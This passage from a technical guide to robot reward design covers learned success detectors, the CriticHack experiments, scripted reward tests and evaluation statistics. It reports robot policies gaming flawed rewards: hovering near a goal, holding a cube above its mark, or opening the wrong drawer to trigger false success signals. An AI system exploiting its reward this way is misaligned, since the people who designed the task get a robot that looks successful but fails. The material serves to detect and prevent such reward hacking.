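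Slow movements remain a problem because, when the potential is positive, the 1% discount on the next potential can outweigh a small gain and make the shaping reward negative. Suppose the carrying score rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over 40 cm. At a potential of 0.55, the cube has to approach the mark at more than about 7.4 cm/s for the reward to be positive, but near the table the gripper should stay below 5 cm/s. Moving slowly still earns more than standing still, so the shaping reward favours progress, but only weakly.

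Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with a potential that grows exponentially with progress, by a factor of 32 in their experiments. With such a potential, if carrying the cube were the whole task, moving it towards its mark faster than about 1.2 cm/s would earn a positive reward at any distance.

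## Detecting success and failure from camera images

The success test for the cube requires the cube's position and tilt, what it is touching, and how far its neighbours have moved. A simulator can provide all of this exactly. A real arm can measure its joint angles and perhaps the force on its wrist, but has only camera images of everything else. Gürtler and colleagues could compute their success condition on real hardware because their cameras tracked a single known cube. Few tasks have such a tracker. A flexible drive belt has no single position to measure, and a memory card that sits a millimetre too high in its slot looks much like one that is fully inserted.

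Designers often use a *success detector*, a learned model that estimates from images the probability that the task is done. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program gives the success reward and usually ends the episode.

### Building a detector for one task

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person corrects a real robot while it learns. Its tasks included inserting a memory card and threading a timing belt over two pulleys. For each task, an operator manually steered the robot for about five minutes, which typically gave 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. The team trained a classifier on these examples and used it as the only source of the success reward, which was +1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. If the classifier made mistakes, they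 collected more examples of the situations that caused them.

The finished classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, and the trained robots succeeded in every test attempt. Accuracy is a weak measure here, though, because there were five negative examples for every positive one, so a classifier that always output "not done" would be right 83% of the time. If a classifier with 95% accuracy made all its mistakes on negative examples, it would label 6% of them as successes.

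*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) builds on HIL-SERL for four insertion tasks, two from an electronics production line. The program gives a reward of 1 only when the classifier's output is above 0.85. Partly inserted cards are common in the memory-card task, and a lower threshold would be more likely to accept them. The trained robots succeeded in 98% to 100% of their final attempts.

A high threshold suits a detector that misses successes only occasionally. If it misses a placed cube on one step, the arm can leave the cube alone and receive a reward that is 1% smaller on the next. But if it misses every cube in shadow, the arm never gets a reward for placing one there. The positive examples therefore need to cover the lighting and positions that the robot will encounter.

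### When a false success ends the episode

Suppose the detector wrongly reports success on 2% of the steps where the cube is not in place, and these errors are independent across steps. An arm that does nothing for 200 steps then has a $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$ chance of receiving the success reward. The error rate would have to fall to about one step in 20,000 to reduce that chance to 1%.

The table compares that idle arm with one that places the cube on its 60th step, assuming that the detector always recognises a real success and that the learner bootstraps at the time limit.

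| Detector and reward | Return for doing nothing | Return for placing the cube |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, +1 ends the episode | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2% false successes, +1 ends the episode | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 2% false successes, 1 per step, episode continues | 2 | 56 |

If an episode ends whenever the detector reports success, false positives let a robot that idles receive almost as much reward as one that does the task. The same errors hardly matter if the episode continues, because a false success is rewarded for one step and a real one for every step that follows. Ending the episode on a false success also stops the robot in the wrong state, so it collects no data on how to get from there to the goal.

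Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a detector that is wrong about one is usually wrong about the next. Because errors cluster in this way, fewer idle attempts receive a false success than in the calculation, which assumes independent errors. But when an error depends on the scene, the robot can learn to cause it.

A detector that uses only an overhead camera might classify a cube held above the mark as placed. If the arm can reach that pose on its 40th step, the false success returns 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a real placement on the 60th. Training will then favour holding the cube in the air, even if such images made up a tiny share of the detector's errors before training. An error rate measured on a fixed set of images doesn't account for this, because the policy changes which images the detector receives.

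### Detectors that work across tasks

Several groups have tried to avoid training a new classifier for each task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings of robots and people, many of them failed attempts. Given a video and a written instruction, Robometer estimates for each frame the task's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. In part of its training, the model predicts which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. The worse video may be a real failure, a recording of a different task, or a successful attempt with part played backwards.

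Robometer was tested on a real robot arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The reward at each step was the estimated progress minus 1, except on the successful step, when the 1 was not subtracted. The episode ended when the success probability exceeded 0.6, or after 240 steps. Every step before the end earns zero or less, so a false success would also end the penalties early.

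The comparison was with RoboReward, an earlier model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. Here a grade of 5 ended the episode.

| Model | Correct success signals in training | False success signals | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

The robot's original policy succeeded 20% of the time. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the arm moved something other than the bowl. In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. RoboReward often counted corn that had landed beside the pot as a success. The program then moved on to the lid, and the arm learned to drop corn in various parts of the dish rack. The arm's success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward, while training with Robometer raised it to 70%.

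Robometer gave no false signals, which is encouraging, but this result comes from only 18 signals on one task. A detector whose signals were wrong one time in ten would still get 18 right in a row about 15% of the time.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a general video-and-language model without extra training. It gives the model the video and a statement that the robot completes the task, then reads the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word. This avoids asking for a numerical grade, which such models produce unreliably.

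To detect success, they combine the rise in this score over the attempt with a yes-or-no question about the whole video. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, the larger of two models scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the smaller model and 93.0% for Robometer.

These figures describe how well a method sorts finished attempts. A detector that can end an episode has to be right at every step, which is much harder, as the cube example shows. Chen and colleagues warn that their scores can be noisy when a task depends on precise alignment or small objects, and the cube task, with its 2 cm tolerance on a 4 cm cube, may be one of these.

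They also tested whether the scores depend on the instruction. They scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and calculated what share of the total score came from the matching pairs. The share was 42% for TOPReward with the smaller model and 15% for Robometer, compared with 5% expected by chance.

### Success and wrong-object failures rising together

A reward model whose score depends only weakly on the instruction can do damage that the usual checks miss. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, trained robot policies using reward models that received only images. They used the simulator's records to see what the policies did.

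In the main task, an arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In a second task, the arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red.

Each training run started with a policy learned from demonstrations and trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts. The reward came at the end of each attempt and was usually Robometer's success probability for the last frame. Control runs had the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but their reward came from the simulator's measure of how far the correct drawer was open. Luo and colleagues tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2%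 of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress reward with its 0.6 stopping rule | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's own test | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise under the simulator's test is well within the margin of error. Three more runs with Robometer and three more controls gave a similar result. Across all eight runs of each, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's test. About half of Robometer's gain in success came from attempts where the arm opened both drawers.

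The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues tested policies from three training runs per reward, with 40 attempts per policy. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the control policies in 10.0%, and the Robometer policies in 24.2%. The difference between the Robometer and control policies could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

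A designer who looked only at the success rate would have seen it rise. The detector's accuracy would have looked good too. On the initial policy's attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts in which the arm achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two groups:

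$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

### Why both outcomes grow

Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial share of attempts with outcome $c$, the best policy changes it to

$$p(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

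where both averages are over the initial policy's attempts. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and $\beta$ were 0.5, the share of successes would rise from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The share of attempts in which the arm achieved little would fall.

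Luo and colleagues used the stacking task to test this explanation before training. The initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacks the decoy, it does so instead of stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. They therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if the near-red decoy stood in the favoured position. Their share rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. In two other arrangements, where they predicted no increase, it fell from 18% to zero. Training with the simulator's test eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three.

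Robometer's score depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. When the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. When it was changed to "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. RoboReward had the same fault.

The 0.6 threshold did not help. In 4,464 drawer attempts from a more restricted version of the experiment, Robometer's success test signaled success in 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of actual successes and 2% of other failures. About 41% of its success signals were false. None were false in the bowl task, probably because a bowl is easier to distinguish from its surroundings than one drawer is from another.

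The test also fired earlier for the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for a real success. If the reward includes a penalty for every step, opening the wrong drawer could therefore earn a higher return than opening the right one. In the three training runs with this stopping rule, the rule affected only the calculated return, and every simulated attempt ran to the end. Those runs show how the rule distorts the reward, but not the additional effect of losing the data after a false success.

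### Adding examples of the mistake

The best-supported remedy is to train a detector on the failures it has to reject. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts. Most of the attempts came from policies from earlier training, some of which had learned from a flawed reward. The team then used the classifier as a reward, either alone or multiplied by Robometer's score. Training with these rewards started from a second policy, which had a success rate of 23.0% and a wrong-object rate of 16.6%.

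| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Small classifier | +15.9 | −1.1 |
| Robometer times the classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Simulator's own test | +13.3 | −1.6 |

A few hundred labels for one task helped more than a million general recordings, but the general recordings still help to tell good attempts from bad ones more generally. Liang and colleagues measured how well Robometer ranked failed, partial and successful attempts on a scale from −1 to 1. It scored 0.64, which fell to 0.56 without videos of other tasks as negative examples and to 0.48 without the partly reversed videos. Videos of other tasks are easy to recognize as negatives, however, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which a robot does the right thing to the wrong object in the same scene.

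In simulation, the designer can correct the images instead. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the video again and scores the new video with Robometer. The upper drawer then appears unmoved, so opening it earns no reward. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's test. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the share of wrong-object stacks fell to zero. Rendering the video again without moving anything back did not help.

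Two simpler corrections failed. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" gave wrong-object failures higher scores than successes. Giving no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because almost every successful attempt nudged another drawer. The cube's success test has a looser limit, allowing its neighbours to move by up to 1 cm.

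### Repeated signals, other sensors and people

Requiring several positive results in a row removes brief errors. If the detector wrongly reports success on 2% of steps, and these errors are independent, the chance of three in a row at some point in a 200-step attempt is only about 0.16%, compared with 98% for at least one error. If it recognises a real success on 95% of steps, waiting for three positive results in a row takes 3.3 steps on average. The ten-step hold in the cube's success condition gives even more protection. These checks don't prevent lasting errors, such as accepting the wrong drawer as the right one, because the drawer stays open and every new image of it looks the same.

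Extra cameras help when the existing views don't show whether the task succeeded or failed. HIL-SERL uses wrist cameras and adds side cameras where the wrist view doesn't cover the scene. In the cube task, a camera at table height would show the gap under the cube if the arm were holding it above its mark. More views would probably not have fixed the drawer task, because the drawers were already visible and the error was in matching them to the instruction.

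The robot's own sensors can check part of the success condition without images. Joint angles show whether the gripper is open, whether it is 5 cm from where it let go, and whether the arm has stopped. If the program requires these checks as well as a positive result from the detector, a cube still in the gripper can't count as placed. Gripper height could distinguish the upper drawer from the middle one while the arm is pulling, and reveal a card that is not fully inserted, provided the card hasn't slipped in the fingers. These checks take little computation, but the experiments with Robometer and CriticHack do not measure how many false successes they would prevent.

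A person can also confirm each reported success before the program gives the reward. In the bowl task, the two models produced 18 and 51 success signals during training, few enough for a person to check, and someone already had to reset the scene between episodes. If the person rejects a signal, the program should withhold the +1 and let the episode continue, or record a truncation if the arm has to stop. Each rejected image is a new labelled example of the detector's mistakes. The person should also check some of the attempts that ran out of time, because the detector may have missed successes there.

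Checking a detector before training takes less work than supervising the whole run. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting one set of attempts from the initial policy, labelling each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the average scores. The reward is suspect if wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check used 120 to 512 attempts and its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. All nine studies used the same two tasks, and the designer has to think of the wrong object in advance.

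### Safety failures that cameras miss

Much less evidence exists on detecting safety failures from images. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 100 attempts at seven household tasks, including 70 failed attempts. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as a dropped object or a spill. In the other half, the robot stalled or stopped too soon. Their program flagged a failure when estimated progress fell over a short run of frames.

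On average across the tasks, this method caught 77% of the failures and wrongly flagged 30% of the successes as failures. RoboReward caught 69% of the failures and wrongly flagged 37% of the successes. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrongly flagged no successes but caught only 20% of the failures.

These error rates are too high for an alarm to trigger a terminal failure. Suppose the trained arm fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts. At Robometer's rates, there would be about 39 correct alarms and 285 false ones, so nearly nine in ten alarms would end a good attempt. The alarms could still help choose which videos a person should watch.

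The test also covered task failures, which differ from breaches of a safety limit. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact force or grasp firmness, and that they did not train it to recognise safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate safety output trained on labelled examples.

On camera, the arm pressing with 45 N looks the same as it does pressing with 35 N until the cube cracks, so checking the 40 N limit requires the force sensor. A camera is better suited to events that are visible before they do harm, such as a cube sliding towards the edge of the table or a hand reaching into the workspace. Estimated progress falls only after the object has dropped or the contents have spilled, which is too late to prevent the harm.

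## Testing the design before and after training

The success test, the failure test and the reward are ordinary code, so a designer can check them on invented states and scripted attempts before any training. These checks take minutes, and an undetected fault can waste a full training run.

### Hand-built states

The designer starts with a state that should pass the success test and changes one thing at a time. The cube's test has eleven conditions, counting the ten-step hold, so it needs at least eleven near misses. Each should lie just beyond one threshold and have a partner just inside it. The designer should write down the expected answers before running the code. Some useful cases are:

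| State or short sequence | Success? | Failure? | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube 1.9 cm from the mark, everything else in order for ten steps | Yes | No | Wrong units |
| The same, but 2.1 cm from the mark | No | No | Tolerance too loose |
| Cube on the mark, turned by 90 degrees | Yes | No | Angle measured from one fixed side |
| Cube held 1 mm above the mark | No | No | No check for contact with the table |
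| Nine good steps, one bad, nine good | No | No | Hold count not reset |
| 45 N for 20 milliseconds between decisions, then a perfect placement | No | Yes | Force read only once per decision |
| Motor above its torque limit for 19 steps, then below it | No | No | Count off by one |

Checking values exactly on a threshold also helps. The failure test for the cube triggers above 40 N, while the success test requires the force to have stayed below 40 N. At exactly 40 N, the attempt can no longer succeed but doesn't end. A sensor that reports whole newtons could easily produce this reading. The simplest fix is to record the violation once and have both tests use that record.

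The starting states need a check too. If the simulator places the cube at random within a 40 cm square around the mark, about one start in 127 puts it within 2 cm of the mark. Some of these attempts would succeed while the arm did nothing. Simulating a few thousand starts with the arm held still reveals the problem, and the program can then reject such starts.

### Ranking scripted behaviours

The next check is to compute the returns of several scripted behaviours and see whether they rank in the order the designer wants. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this check to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave a higher return to the car that crashed.

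Suppose a designer gives the cube arm −0.02 on every step to encourage speed, and +0.05 on every step when the cube is within 5 cm of its mark. Success earns +1 and crushing the cube earns −1. The corrected reward keeps only the success and crushing terms, and adds a partial termination of 0.1 for each step on which a motor exceeds its sustained torque limit.

In the table, the cube is within 5 cm of its mark for the last 20 steps of each success, and from the 41st step onwards when the arm hovers. In the success with a violation, the arm strains a motor for 15 steps. The designer wants the behaviours ranked in the order listed, with hovering and doing nothing tied.

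| Behaviour | Flawed reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed quickly, on step 60 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Succeed slowly, on step 150 | −1.09 | 0.22 |
| Succeed on step 50 with a strained motor | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Do nothing | −2.00 | 0 |
| Hover near the mark | 1.34 | 0 |
| Crush the cube on step 1 | −1.02 | −1.00 |

The flawed reward gives hovering the highest return. It also ranks a success that strains a motor above a clean success, and crushing the cube above a slow success. Removing the bonus and the penalty per step corrects the rankings of hovering and crushing the cube, and the partial termination cuts the return for the success that strains a motor from 0.61 to 0.13.

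The scripts for hovering and doing nothing need to run well past the 200-step limit, because the learner bootstraps at that limit and so counts the rewards it expects afterward. Rewards after step 1,000 are negligible.

If the designer adds potential-based shaping, the six scripts also test the shaping code. When the scripts start from the same state, shaping should change every return by the same amount. If one return changes by a different amount, the code is probably using a nonzero potential at an ending where it should be zero.

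Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of attempts with the reward's ranking, pair by pair. If $P$ pairs are in the same order and $Q$ are in the opposite order, the score without ties is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the reverse order. Ties need a small adjustment. The flawed cube reward puts seven pairs in the right order and seven in the wrong order, so it scores 0, while the corrected reward scores 1.

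In the test task, a small grid game, scores from 12 varied attempts closely matched scores from 1,200. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning also chose between pairs of rewards. They picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. A program supplied the "expert" ranking of attempts, so the study didn't test how well people rank them or measure how long that takes.

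### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward can rank single attempts correctly and still lead a robot to take too much risk. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that crashes in one drive out of ten averages 4, so driving scores higher than staying parked, although most people would rather leave such a car parked.

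Knox and colleagues calculate, for each of the nine driving rewards, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns. Even the most cautious reward would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

The corrected cube reward also fails this check, because its penalty of 1 makes an attempt worthwhile at a success rate of only 53%. A penalty that small suits only early training. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the real penalty in advance as part of the task and treating the smaller early penalty as temporary shaping.

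### Two tasks with three states

A correct reward can still produce the wrong behaviour if the training code mishandles the end of an episode. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that reveal this problem. Each has three states. From state 0, every action leads to state 1. From state 1, the agent can return to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most ten steps.

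In one task, every step earns +1, so the best policy moves back and forth until time runs out, for a total of 10. In the other, every step earns −1, so the best policy leaves as soon as it can, for a total of −2. The designer trains on both tasks with the code intended for the robot and compares the totals:

| Total with +1 per step | Total with −1 per step | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | No bias |
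| 2 | −2 | Bias towards ending early |
| 10 | −10 | Bias towards continuing |
| Varies between runs | Varies between runs | The learner probably ignores endings |

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times for 500,000 steps. They tested three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Two matched the expert when the best policy was to continue the episode, but did worse than random actions when it was to end it. The third had the opposite bias, towards ending the episode. Another algorithm learned from comparisons between attempts, but its code didn't account for episodes that ended early. It matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random actions in others, so a single run could have missed the fault.

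These tasks were designed for learned rewards, but hand-written rewards can end up with the same bias. For example, some training code subtracts the average reward from every step, which has the same effect as adding a constant.

The +1 task can also reveal a mislabelled time limit, even when the behaviour looks correct. With a discount factor of 0.99, a learner that bootstraps at the ten-step limit should value state 0 at 100. If the code records the limit as a termination, the estimate will settle at about 9 instead.

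### What to log during training

The program should log why each episode ended, how long it lasted, and how often and by how much the robot exceeded each limit. It should record the result of the true success test, the task reward and the shaping reward separately.

Average return can't replace these records. Under the corrected cube reward, an average of 0.22 could come from an arm that places every cube in 15 seconds. It could also come from one that places 40% of its cubes in six seconds and otherwise does nothing, or from one that places 66% and crushes 23%.

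The previous table of training plots covered penalties of the wrong size. Other common symptoms are:

| Symptom | Likely cause | First fix |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises but true success doesn't | The reward pays for something other than finishing | Watch the episodes with the highest returns |
| Most episodes time out with the cube near its mark | Hovering earns more than finishing | Remove the per-step bonus or turn it into a potential |
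| Many successes in the first dozen steps | Some starting states already pass the test | Reject those starts |
| The detector reports more successes than the true test | False positives | Label the mistakes and retrain the detector |
| Success and violations rise together | Breaking a limit saves time | Raise the cap on partial termination |
| Values near the goal fall as time-outs become common | The code records the time limit as a termination | Correct the flag |
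| One kind of ending never occurs | Its test may be broken | Rerun the hand-built states |
| Training runs differ widely | Success depends on lucky exploration | Use easier starting positions |

To find out why something happened, the designer needs timestamped sensor readings and commands as well as the log entry. *Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip unsuitable or the movement late, and the log entry alone doesn't show which.

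When a trained robot does something odd, the designer has to find out whether the reward or the training caused it. Knox and colleagues suggest editing a recorded attempt as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. The designer can then add both versions to the scripted set.

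A reward adjusted until the robot behaves well may suit only one algorithm and one length of training. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards this way. Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of change based on observed behaviour. The designer can adjust a shaping reward that is kept separate from the task reward. The designer can also correct how the reward measures the outcome, if the behaviour shows that they had overlooked something.

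### Reporting the result

A success rate and a violation rate reported separately don't show how often a success involved a violation. Suppose that in 300 attempts the arm places 270 cubes cleanly, places 15 with a strained motor, runs out of time 12 times and crushes 3 cubes. Its success rate is 95%, but only 90% of its attempts succeeded without a violation. The report should give all four counts, along with how often a person had to intervene.

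The final test should differ from the one used in training, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the training test. If a camera-based detector supplied the reward, a tracker or a person can judge the final attempts. If the reward came from the cube's full success test, the designer can check whether the second gripper collects the cube.

Returns can also hide a missed requirement. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, by Yu, Wu and Ke, describes a simulated two-legged walker that had to run fast with its body upright and its torso above a set height. A policy trained on the benchmark's reward stayed upright but did not keep its torso high enough, even though the reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness. The paper's alternative defines the task with a separate pass-or-fail test for each requirement and learns a reward from comparisons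 between attempts. The resulting policy ran as fast and met the other two requirements, though its movements were less steady. Because training used those tests, a final evaluation would still need different ones.

The number of attempts limits what a designer can claim about a robot's success rate. If the true success rate is $q$ and attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $q^n$. For example, a robot with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in ten out of ten attempts about one time in 20. The table gives the number of attempts needed to support a claim with 95% confidence.

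| Claimed success rate | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The same numbers apply to safety. To claim that the arm crushes at most one cube in 1,000, the designer needs 2,995 attempts without a crushed cube, or nearly 17 hours at three attempts a minute. The designer has to fix the number of attempts beforehand, because stopping after a lucky streak would invalidate the calculation.

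Comparing two policies takes more attempts than evaluating one. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 90% requires about 60 attempts per policy. For rates of 90% and 95%, it requires about 430 per policy. These attempts can show that one trained policy is better than another, but showing that one reward is better than another requires several training runs with each reward.

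### Rewards and tests written by language models

Language models can now write reward code from a description of the task. An early system, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), ran the generated code and returned any error messages to the model, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. But code that runs without errors can still reward the wrong thing. A four-legged robot that was supposed to lie down learned to do so the wrong way up, and a person had to watch the video and specify which side should be on top.

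ARCHIE, a 2025 system, also has the model write the success and failure tests. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code in one go, without revising it after training. A person still described both conditions in words, including the relevant geometry. To discourage hovering, ARCHIE sets the success reward by a fixed formula:

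$$R = 10\,T\,\max(\text{sum of the positive rewards on that step},\ 1)$$

$T$ is the maximum number of steps, 1,000. If the positive rewards are highest at success, this is at least ten times everything the robot could have earned before then. That guarantee ignores discounting, and at their discount factor of 0.99, hovering could still be worth more than a success more than about 460 steps away.

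Turcato and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot on ten tasks, including pushing and insertion, with three training runs per reward. The generated rewards gave high success rates on most tasks, while simple distance-based rewards worked on only a few. They also demonstrated some of the policies on the real robot. Each evaluation averaged only ten attempts, so small differences between tasks mean little.

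The generated failure test also triggers at the time limit, and the program stores success, failure and time-outs under a single "done" flag. A standard value update would therefore treat a time-out as a termination. Having one model write both the reward and the success test is also risky, because if it misunderstands the task, both can be wrong in the same way and the measured success rate will look fine.

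*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on how the robot completes the task. The system uses GPT-5, a later OpenAI model that also accepts images. It divides the instruction into subtasks, writes several rewards and trains a policy with each. It then uses images of the attempts to identify what went wrong and revises the best reward, over five rounds in all. The paper compares the system with Eureka, an earlier method that revises rewards using only numerical results.

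In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. An early version of the reward achieved full success but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction, because the robot pushed the package with its torso. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The system then changed the reward function so that moving the package gave a large reward only while both hands were touching it, and the instruction-following score eventually rose to 0.68.

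Across four humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues' system scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its 42% success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two methods had similar results on both measures.

Another model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores after examining five videos per policy, from three training runs per task. Using a different model from the one that wrote the rewards reduces the risk of bias, but both could miss the same mistake. (The paper describes each score as a grade from 1 to 5 divided by 5. The lowest possible score would then be 0.2, yet it reports one of 0.08, so the exact scale is unclear.)

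Scripted behaviours are just as useful for testing generated reward code. Lee and colleagues print the first reward their system wrote for plugging in a charger. Holding the charger just short of the socket earns about 6.6 per step, and a successful step earns up to 14.8. At their discount factor of 0.95, holding it there forever is worth about 130. If the episode ended at success, the robot would therefore earn more by never plugging the charger in. If the episode continued, success would be worth up to 296. The system was prompted to include a large one-time reward for success, but its code gives that reward on every successful step, so whether this reward works depends on whether success ends the episode, which is set outside the reward code.

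### Checks that still need a person

A program can run all of these tests, but a person has to supply the expected answers, such as whether a slow success is better than a fast one with a strained motor, how many crushed cubes are acceptable, and which way up a robot should lie. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty reward using comparisons between whole attempts, but it simulated the human judgements from a known correct reward, which a designer who needed the repair wouldn't have.

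A person also has to look for behaviour that no test covers, in successful attempts as well as failures, because the humanoid that pushed with its torso passed its success test. A designer could watch 59 successful attempts chosen at random. If none contains anything unwanted, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than one success in 20 does, provided the problem is visible on video. Somebody should also inspect the placed cubes for cracks, which may be too fine for the camera.
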